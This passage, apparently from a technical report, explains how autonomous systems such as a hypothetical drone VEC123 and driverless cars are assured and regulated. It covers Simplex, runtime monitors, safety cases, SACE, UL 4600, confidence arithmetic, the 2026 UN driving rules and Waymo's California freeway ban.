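Simplex also needs a safe backup action. A ground robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft fly in circles and that spacecraft move to a safe orbit. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, VEC123 would need a circle nearly 900 metres across, free of hills and other traffic. Circling would gain time without ending the danger, because VEC123 could continue only until its fuel ran low.

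Backup actions can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might enter forbidden airspace when it climbs to avoid the ground. Whether that is acceptable depends on the situation.

Even stopping can be dangerous. Benjumea and colleagues warn that their robot might stop near a hazard. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes another nuclear inspection robot, which halts when radiation exceeds an upper limit and waits for recovery. It therefore stops where the radiation is too high, and a person may have to go there to fetch it.

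### Checking that a certificate still applies

Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose a system that looks for signs that it has left the limits of its certificate or is about to. An independent body sets those limits, so despite the paper's title, the system doesn't certify itself.

The agent program uses four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the certification, the self model describes the system's parts and their condition, the task model lists the system's jobs, and the interaction model specifies what the system must tell people. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can use the self model to detect that something is wrong, and rely on another sensor or change the mission.

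In their main example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the operator at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send

The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and reports a violation. That doesn't follow, because the definition implies only that the aircraft can't send *or* can't receive. However, Fisher and colleagues have the agent then consider whether only reception has failed, in which case the aircraft could still meet the requirement. Without that step, the agent might make an unnecessary emergency landing.

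They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because certification documents are long and informal. Monitoring will not detect violations of a limit if nobody has written a monitor for it.

### Approval that widens and narrows

*Dynamic certification* would also let the limits change. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) define an approval as a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Regulators and designers revise the list as evidence comes in. Testing moves from the laboratory to closely controlled trials in real surroundings, then to monitored use, but can return to an earlier stage at any point. The researchers compare this to the staged approval of medicines.

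Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its data connection, which could put it on top of a delivery robot. They model the drone's moves on a grid, with one probability of losing the connection and another of regaining it. If the two probabilities are equal, the drone completes its delivery without such an incident at least about 93% of the time. A regulator might permit flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 15%, which could allow suburbs but exclude a city centre with thick concrete buildings. Better radios, more signal towers or a rule that the drone lands only on rooftops could then allow flights in more places, although a drone that landed on a rooftop might have to wait there for a long time.

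A figure of 93% would be far too low for a real certificate, but a limit on lost connections is easier to test than a limit on accidents. Nineteen independent moves without a lost connection would show with 95% confidence that the probability of losing the connection during a move is below 15%, whereas showing that fatal accidents are rare takes an enormous amount of operation. The claim that the connection limit keeps accidents rare still depends on the model.

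A regulator who adopted these ideas would approve a procedure as well as a machine. Bakirtzis and colleagues say the law would have to define the stages of deployment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes grounds for suspending approval, including serious incidents, inaccurate evidence and changes beyond the approved scope. The regulator would also need complete data from operators, who have an interest in keeping their permission. It would have to accept the monitors as evidence too. An aircraft can't stop when its permission ends mid-flight, so the original certificate would need to cover the flight home or an emergency landing.

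### Retraining a learned component

Retraining the neural network that detects other aircraft for VEC123 might reduce its errors overall but still introduce new ones. Suppose the old network missed 500 of 10,000 test aircraft, and the new one finds 200 of those but misses 100 that the old one found. The number missed falls to 400, but if those 100 are all grey aircraft against grey cloud, VEC123 has become more dangerous in cloudy weather.

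*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore advises against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved, and calls for an analysis of what each safety-relevant change affects. For the new detector, the result might look like this:

| Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Model checking of the Executive | Still valid if the detector sends the same kinds of report |
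| Proof about the flight controls | Still valid if they don't use the detector |
| Detection rates and robustness proofs | Developers must produce them again for the new network |
| Tests of the whole aircraft | Count only as far as there is reason to think the new detector is no worse |

Abeywickrama and colleagues want software to help with this sorting. After an update, it would mark each claim about the system as valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence according to cost and importance. They have built only the part that handles evidence from before deployment.

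*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests faster certificate renewal for minor updates, but it is hard to tell in advance which updates are minor. The number of parameters changed is a poor guide, because retraining can change every parameter of a network and hardly affect its behaviour, or change a few and make it fail in dangerous cases. Comparing the old and new versions on the same test images, separately for each kind of weather and aircraft, gives a better indication of how much the behaviour has changed.

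A system that learns during operation has no fixed version to test. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, warns that such a system may differ substantially from the one that assessors examined 90 days earlier. In its example of a delivery robot in a care home, the robot's behaviour changes only through numbered releases, each of which must pass tests for new faults.

Simplex can reduce this work. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when the primary controller changes, though they still want some confidence in that controller. This works for a retrained network that only proposes manoeuvres. But if the monitor relies on a retrained detector to find other aircraft, the update also changes the safeguard.

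## Joining the evidence in a safety case

The evidence about VEC123 includes a proof about its agent program, detection rates for its sensor, calculations about its flight controls, simulated encounters and monitoring records. No single item shows that the aircraft is safe, so engineers combine them all in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating domain. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), standards recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste management. United Nations rules for driverless vehicles now require one.

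### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims are statements about the system, such as "the sensor reports every intruder by the time it is 3 kilometres away". Evidence consists of the observations, measurements and proofs that support them. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates what the evidence measures from what engineers conclude from it. In one of its examples, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage. But the count left out the planes that hadn't returned. Abraham Wald realised that those were the planes with heavy engine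 damage, and advised armouring the engines.

For VEC123, the model checker AJPF found no violation of a formula. Engineers have to argue that this result means the agent program, the Executive, responds to every intruder the sensor reports.

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal divides into smaller ones. Circles contain solutions, which refer to the evidence. Other shapes hold assumptions and context, such as the operating domain. A small black square marks a point that needs a supporting argument, for example that the list of hazards is complete. GSN makes it easy to see which claims depend on which, but a diagram that follows all the rules of GSN can still contain a bad argument.

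### A safety case for VEC123

The following fragment covers only collisions with other aircraft, and its figures are illustrative. The top claim is that VEC123 collides with another aircraft at most once in a billion flight hours within its operating domain. That domain is daytime flight over a stretch of open country, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The argument assumes that intruders there come one at a time and fly no faster than 50 metres per second.

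By the earlier calculation, VEC123 can meet this target only if it fails in at most 10 encounters per million. The strategy is to divide these allowed failures among the parts of the system.

| Subclaim | Failures allowed per million encounters | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sensor reports every intruder by the time it is 3 kilometres away | 6 | Tests on representative encounters, and records of the detector's development |
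| Decision: the Executive orders avoidance within 5 seconds of a report | 1 | The AJPF proof, and timing tests on the flight computer |
| Control: the planner issues a safe path within 2 seconds, and the aircraft completes the turn within 15 | 2 | Checks of planned paths, analysis of the aircraft's motion, and flight tests |
| People: the remote pilot does not override a correct manoeuvre, and ground crew keep the sensor working | 1 | Trials with pilots, and maintenance records |
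| Change: the aircraft flies only with the versions that assessors examined | None | Update procedures, and a check of the software before each flight |

By the 3/n bound, it would take 500,000 encounters without a miss to support the detection figure. The claim about change has no allowance because the other figures apply only while that claim is true.

The proof sits under the decision claim, but it needs support there too. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, list what engineers must show before a proof counts as evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. For the Executive, this means:

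1. The formula holds in the model.
2. The formula captures the requirement.
3. The model represents the Executive and its surroundings well enough.
4. The engineers carried out the analysis in a trustworthy way, with tools that assessors have reason to trust.

AJPF establishes only the first of these claims. The second is false as stated because the formula has no deadline, so the safety case also needs the timing tests. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and want engineers to combine them with testing. *ACCESS* (2024) similarly uses a proof as evidence about the safety controller within a larger safety case for an underwater vehicle.

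### How one false assumption defeats the case

Suppose the air force starts low-level training in the area with jets that fly at 200 metres per second. A jet and VEC123 flying head-on would approach each other at 250 metres per second. Detecting the jet at 3 kilometres would leave 12 seconds before a collision, but VEC123 may need 22 seconds to react, plan and turn. The aircraft may therefore collide partway through the turn, even if the sensor reports the jet on time and the Executive, planner and flight controls all stay within their limits.

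The proof is still valid, and every subclaim in the table may still be true, but the top claim no longer follows from them. Even rare encounters with jets can make it false. If VEC123 meets a jet head-on once in 10 million flight hours, and one in ten of those meetings ends in a collision, the jets alone cause ten collisions per billion hours, which is ten times the limit.

Engineers could remove the training area from the operating domain or fit a sensor with a longer range. The two aircraft close 5.5 kilometres in 22 seconds, so a camera with that range would also need better visibility than the 5-kilometre minimum the case now allows.

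### The eight stages of SACE

SACE, from the University of York, has eight stages. Each stage produces part of the argument, and engineers return to earlier stages when they discover new hazards. Version 1.1, from July 2026, revised the verification stage. For learned components, SACE refers engineers to AMLAS, which also comes from York.

| Stage | What engineers would do for VEC123 |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the aircraft does by itself, in what weather and airspace, and what encounters to expect |
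| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine each decision, such as staying on course, in each state of the surroundings |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set requirements for the whole aircraft, with tighter limits after a failure, such as a lower speed if the sensor loses range |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide these among the parts, for example as time limits of 5, 2 and 15 seconds |
| 5. Design | Justify choices such as adding a second sensor of a different kind |
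| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for ways this design could fail, such as low sun blinding the camera |
| 7. Operation outside the domain | Decide what the aircraft does if visibility drops below 5 kilometres during a flight |
| 8. Verification | Test or prove that the aircraft meets the requirements |

The second stage compares the real state of the world with what the system believes. For VEC123, part of the analysis might look like this:

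| Intruder present | Executive believes there is one | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stay on course | Possible collision |
| Yes | No | Stay on course | Possible collision |
| No | Yes | Turn | Needless turn, perhaps towards other traffic |
| No | No | Stay on course | Safe |

The proof about the Executive covers only the first row. Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief out of their definition of a hazardous scenario, because a false belief is only a possible cause of the scenario. The scenario here is that VEC123 stays on course with an intruder ahead, whatever the Executive believes.

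The seventh stage addresses the risk that a system won't detect it has left its operating domain, which many safety arguments leave out. Hawkins and colleagues suggest building in a margin. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of up to 20, might use 12 as its limit. They also warn against relying on people to take over quickly, since drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steer stably after taking control of an automated car. If remote pilots need about as long, handing VEC123 over to one would not prevent a collision with an intruder 30 seconds away.

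SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume somebody has already defined it, though they describe how hard that is. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should match a careful driver, match one who causes no accidents or beat the average driver, no option won a majority. SACE also covers only work before deployment and one system at a time, so VEC123's claim about change would need further guidance.

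The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* reports that organisations in several sectors, including regulators, use or recommend SACE. The centre publishes the guidance itself, so its report is better evidence that SACE is used than that it works. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for trains still at the concept stage.

### What UL 4600 requires

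Developers who want an assessor to check their safety case against a standard can use UL 4600, which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current edition is the third, from March 2023, which added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL also intends the standard to cover lightweight unmanned aircraft, although the detailed prompts in the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), were written for road vehicles.

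These prompts list topics that the safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, software tools, maintenance and interaction with people. They help engineers avoid overlooking hazards. A prompt about unusual road users, for instance, might have led Uber's engineers to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for performance or acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform with vehicles that differ greatly in safety.

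UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance, and the company need not show the case to anyone outside. Conforming in this way is not certification as Fisher and colleagues define it, which requires an independent body and usually external review.

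### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they challenge:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false. VEC123's camera may miss grey aircraft against grey cloud, contrary to the detection claim.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The developers may have tuned the detector on the same flights they later used to test it.
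- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from subclaims to claim. VEC123 may do everything in the table correctly and turn away from one intruder into the path of another. The training jets are a further example.

Reviewers can go through the diagram and look for each kind of defeater in every claim, piece of evidence and step. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that safety engineers already question their own arguments, but often not explicitly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with its rationale, assumptions and severity. The record matters most when engineers dismiss a defeater, because reviewers can then check their reasons.

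A defeater that engineers can neither refute nor remove may stay in the case as a residual doubt, which whoever approves the system must knowingly accept. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates whether language models can suggest defeaters that people have missed, using the battery of a small unmanned aircraft as an example. A model could quickly produce a long list of suggestions, but engineers would still have to check which are true.

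### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

Reviewers also have to judge how much each piece of evidence should count. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C)

Suppose an aircraft is tested against intruders that fly straight or intruders that turn. A safe aircraft passes either test 99% of the time. An unsafe one passes the first test 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. A safe aircraft is therefore 1.1 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the first test, and 9.9 times as likely to pass the second. A reviewer who started out 50% confident that the aircraft was safe would be 52% confident after a pass in the first test, or 91% confident after a pass in the second.

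Some methods calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the claims below it. The simplest method multiplies the figures, which makes sense when all the lower claims must be true and the doubts about them are independent. For example, with 95% confidence in each of detection, decision and control, confidence in all three is about 86%.

Multiplying confidence levels gives the wrong result when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests give 95% confidence, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying these gives 85.5%, so adding the analysis would seem to make the claim less certain. If the two methods overlook unrelated problems, we should multiply the doubts instead, which gives 5% × 10% = 0.5%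 doubt, or 99.5% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this result by their 90% confidence that the methods are independent, and get about 89.5%. That seems too low, because the tests alone would justify 95%.

When claims cover separate hazards, confidence in them should be averaged, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, while multiplying would give 68.4%. But an average can hide a gap, since it would still be 82.5% with no confidence in the third claim. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby calculate figures only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound.

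Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed multiplying confidence throughout an argument, but no longer recommend it for general use. The resulting confidence in the top-level claim was always very low and depended little on the argument's content. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, examined 12 proposals and got implausible results from every one by altering the proposal's own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method withstands these counterexamples, which is encouraging but doesn't show that its figures predict which systems will be safe.

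Both words and numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nancy Leveson's main objection to safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She would rather analysts tried to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

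The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and missed the serious danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct. An independent adviser supported the case without checking it properly.

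Leveson also found almost no careful research on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Such research is hard to do. For example, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations but also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement could be due to either change. Civil aviation built its good safety record largely under detailed standards such as DO-178C, without safety cases of this kind.

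Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer and call them "risk cases". Independent review can help if reviewers have the time, access and authority to reject a case. The Nimrod's adviser shows that formal independence is not enough, which is a reason to be wary of an in-house assessor who mainly checks that a case is complete.

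Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases, to counter confirmation bias. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they accept that existing safety cases had been "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Under Assurance 2.0, subclaims must logically imply the claim above them, and engineers must state any extra condition this requires. Engineers also search for defeaters and, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes, build counter-cases for the opposite conclusion. They stop only when they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

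For VEC123, engineers would have to write down the limit on intruders' speed under the first rule, and a counter-case that VEC123 *will* hit another aircraft might lead someone to ask who else uses the airspace. This partly answers Leveson's objection, although the same engineers may build a weak counter-case. When to stop is also a matter of judgement, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for the evidence.

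Assurance 2.0 also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers can understand the Executive this well because its plans are explicit, but they can hardly do so for a neural network that recognises aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems and discuss machine learning elsewhere.

None of these replies provides the missing accident data. The argument for using safety cases anyway is stronger for VEC123 than for an ordinary airliner, because existing standards cover so little about autonomy that a regulator could not simply check the aircraft against them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that took a similar view, calling an assurance case, a broader category that includes safety cases, "the most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous aircraft systems.

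## How driverless vehicles are approved

A safety case has legal force only if someone who can keep the vehicle off the road must accept it. In the EU and Japan, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply, and the government can check afterwards.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer gives an authority documents and sample vehicles. Once the authority is satisfied, the manufacturer may sell other vehicles of the same design. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries in a 1958 UN agreement, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. A headlamp with German approval, for example, needs no second approval in Japan.

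American manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and they need no federal permission before selling it. The road safety agency NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. This isn't certification by Fisher and colleagues' definition, because no independent body determines that the vehicle complies.

Self-certification suits rules with clear pass criteria. A manufacturer can measure whether a car stops within a given distance, but it can't determine by measurement alone whether its safety case is convincing. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says he wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). That goal is hard to reconcile with the UN's approach.

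### What functional safety leaves out

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers rate each hazard on how severe the harm could be (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to prevent the harm (up to 3). A total of 7 puts the hazard at integrity level A, and the maximum of 10 puts it at level D, which requires the most rigorous development.

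Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane. The fault rates 3 for severity because the result could be fatal, 4 for exposure because the situation is common, and 1 for controllability because nearly any driver could steer back. The ratings add up to 8, which puts the fault at level B. In a car with no driver, the controllability rating could rise to 3, which would put the same fault at level D. ISO 26262 therefore remains important for driverless cars.

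ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, but not bad driving decisions by a system that is working as designed. For example, a car might drive into a closed lane because its designers never planned for that arrangement of cones, even though its cameras and computer work perfectly. ISO 21448 addresses such cases. A code of practice from the car makers' research association EUCAR (2022) also covers faults and bad decisions in separate chapters. Neither ISO standard specifies how well a car has to drive.

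### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for two closely matched sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as No. 26. This second regulation serves as a template for national laws under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada.

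Both apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain, including systems that can ask a person to take over. They don't cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. The system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver".

That benchmark is more demanding than the human average with which Waymo compares its crash rates, but it isn't quantified. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the UN's guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark, with no approach presumed better than another. They could compare their system with a model of a human driver, or list the behaviour expected of one.

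The result can depend on which model driver is used as the benchmark. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. A model driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops after 48.6 metres, so the automated car should also avoid the collision. A model driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard would hit the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second (25 miles per hour), and an automated car that did the same would still match the benchmark. These figures are illustrative. An authority would have to ask where a manufacturer's own figures came from.

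Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes what manufacturers must provide:

- A safety management system that covers development, production and use. Auditors examine it, which might have exposed Uber's lack of safety staff before the death in Tempe.
- Evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, including reasons to trust the simulator.
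- A safety case.
- Monitoring after release, with reports to the authority on critical and significant events.
- A device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This lets one regulation cover both a city taxi and a motorway lorry, but it also means that two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The same is true under UL 4600, which also sets no level of acceptable risk.

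According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. It can be hard to decide which conditions to include. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some of the other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts postponed the decision.

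### When Regulation No. 185 takes effect

Reports of the June vote gave different dates for the rules to enter into force. UN News expected this in roughly a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), while CLEPA, the parts makers' association, expected it in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

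The United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of the regulation to the agreement's members on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, which should be about 30 January 2027. In early December 2026 it is therefore still legally a draft. UN News may have confused entry into force with the notice, which came about a month after the vote.

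The Global Technical Regulation has been in place since the June 2026 vote (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026), but it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start that process or explain in writing why it can't adopt the rules.

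The UN's guidance on interpreting both texts will come later still. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN will adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, so the first applicants may have to write their safety cases before the guidance is final.

### The place of formal proof

Formal proof seems to have no defined role in these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the Global Technical Regulation, lists the management system, the three kinds of testing, the safety case and monitoring. Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026) gives much the same list. Neither mentions formal proof, whether as a requirement or as a substitute for some of the testing.

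A manufacturer chooses much of the evidence in its safety case, so it could include a proof, but the authority would still need tests of the car's perception. Gardner notes that no single validation method is enough under the rules, which seems right for proofs as well as simulations.

### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

| Place | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
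| EU | Regulation 2022/1426, on type approval | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but much of the detailed regulation is still to come |
| China | Mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| United States | No federal rule on how automated vehicles must drive | NHTSA is working on one |

The EU had its own approval system before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers only fully automated vehicles in three uses: driving within a set area, driving a set route between two hubs, and automated parking. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its own system soon after adoption. That would extend the EU system to cars that hand control back to a driver.

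Britain's Act requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a benchmark close to the UN's. Gardner expects Britain to draw on the UN rules for technical requirements. The Act also covers matters that approval of a vehicle type doesn't settle, such as which companies may operate vehicles without a driver and how regulators supervise vehicles in use.

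China's standard also builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. Its benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). At Level 3, where a person must take over on request, the car must monitor whether the driver is able to do so. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must manoeuvre itself into the safest state it can reach.

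In the United States, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, with a test for each. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include chapters on safety cases, management systems and roadworks, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

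Tests of competence would suit self-certification much better than a safety case would, because a manufacturer can run them and see the result. But a car could pass every test for roadworks and still fail at a layout the tests didn't include. A safety case should address that possibility, but a competent outsider has to judge it. The Global Technical Regulation allows for a designated assessor, a role that American self-certification currently lacks.

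For now, American states decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, and six had received permits to test without one. Waymo was the only company it described as having a deployment permit.

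### Testing that continues after approval

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles will behave. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skill to read them, and machine learning produces systems too complex for anyone to follow. As a fourth reason, Eriksson adds that some of a vehicle's behaviour emerges only when it meets other people on open roads, so inspecting the software more closely would not reveal it.

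He finds that Regulation 2022/1426 responds by limiting where the vehicle may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of examining how each component works, and extending testing into normal use. He thinks the last change makes the public subjects in an experiment that never ends, while regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the vehicles.

If a fleet needs to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate, no authority can have that evidence before the vehicles carry passengers. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the UN rules but calls them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

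Companies usually deploy driverless vehicles in stages, starting with a small fleet in easy conditions and expanding it as evidence comes in. Suppose a new software release causes one injury crash per 100,000 miles, and the company needs a week to notice and withdraw it. At 200 miles a day per car, a fleet of 50 would drive 70,000 miles in that week and cause 0.7 crashes on average, while a fleet of 3,000 would cause 42. But if a fault causes one crash per 10 million miles, the smaller fleet would take nearly three years on average to reveal it, so a first stage without crashes is weak evidence that rare faults are absent.

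Staging makes Eriksson's experiment smaller but does not end it. It also leaves a problem of consent, which weakens Bakirtzis and colleagues' comparison with medicines. Patients agree to take part in a drug trial and passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but a road worker in a closed lane has not agreed to take part in the experiment.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service shows the value and the limits of this approach. After years of driving on city streets, the company began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, citing its experience, comprehensive testing and work with safety officials, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. By July 2026, it had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported. It later resumed freeway driving.

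In August, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a safety plan that let Waymo expand its service to more of the state and use a new vehicle. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The order covered Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

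Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's cars had again driven into active roadworks. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called the freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted. It stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Carscoops reported later in the month that the company had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one with no fix yet.

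California has no type approval, so these events aren't a direct test of the EU regulation, but they fit the pattern Eriksson describes. Driving on public roads revealed the problem, and later revealed that the first recall and pause had not solved it.

His claim that the process never resolves the uncertainty is less convincing for roadworks. Lane closures are foreseeable, and engineers can set them up on a test track with cones, barriers and patrol cars. Engineers could probably have resolved much of this uncertainty before any passenger rode on a freeway.

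The DMV could limit its response because the permits distinguish between kinds of road. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where their crash record is good, and lost permission only on the kind of road where the problem occurred. This is an advantage over a certificate that an authority can only leave in place or withdraw entirely. However, the order applied only in California, and Waymo itself chose to pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas. In early October, before the order, the European Commission had proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

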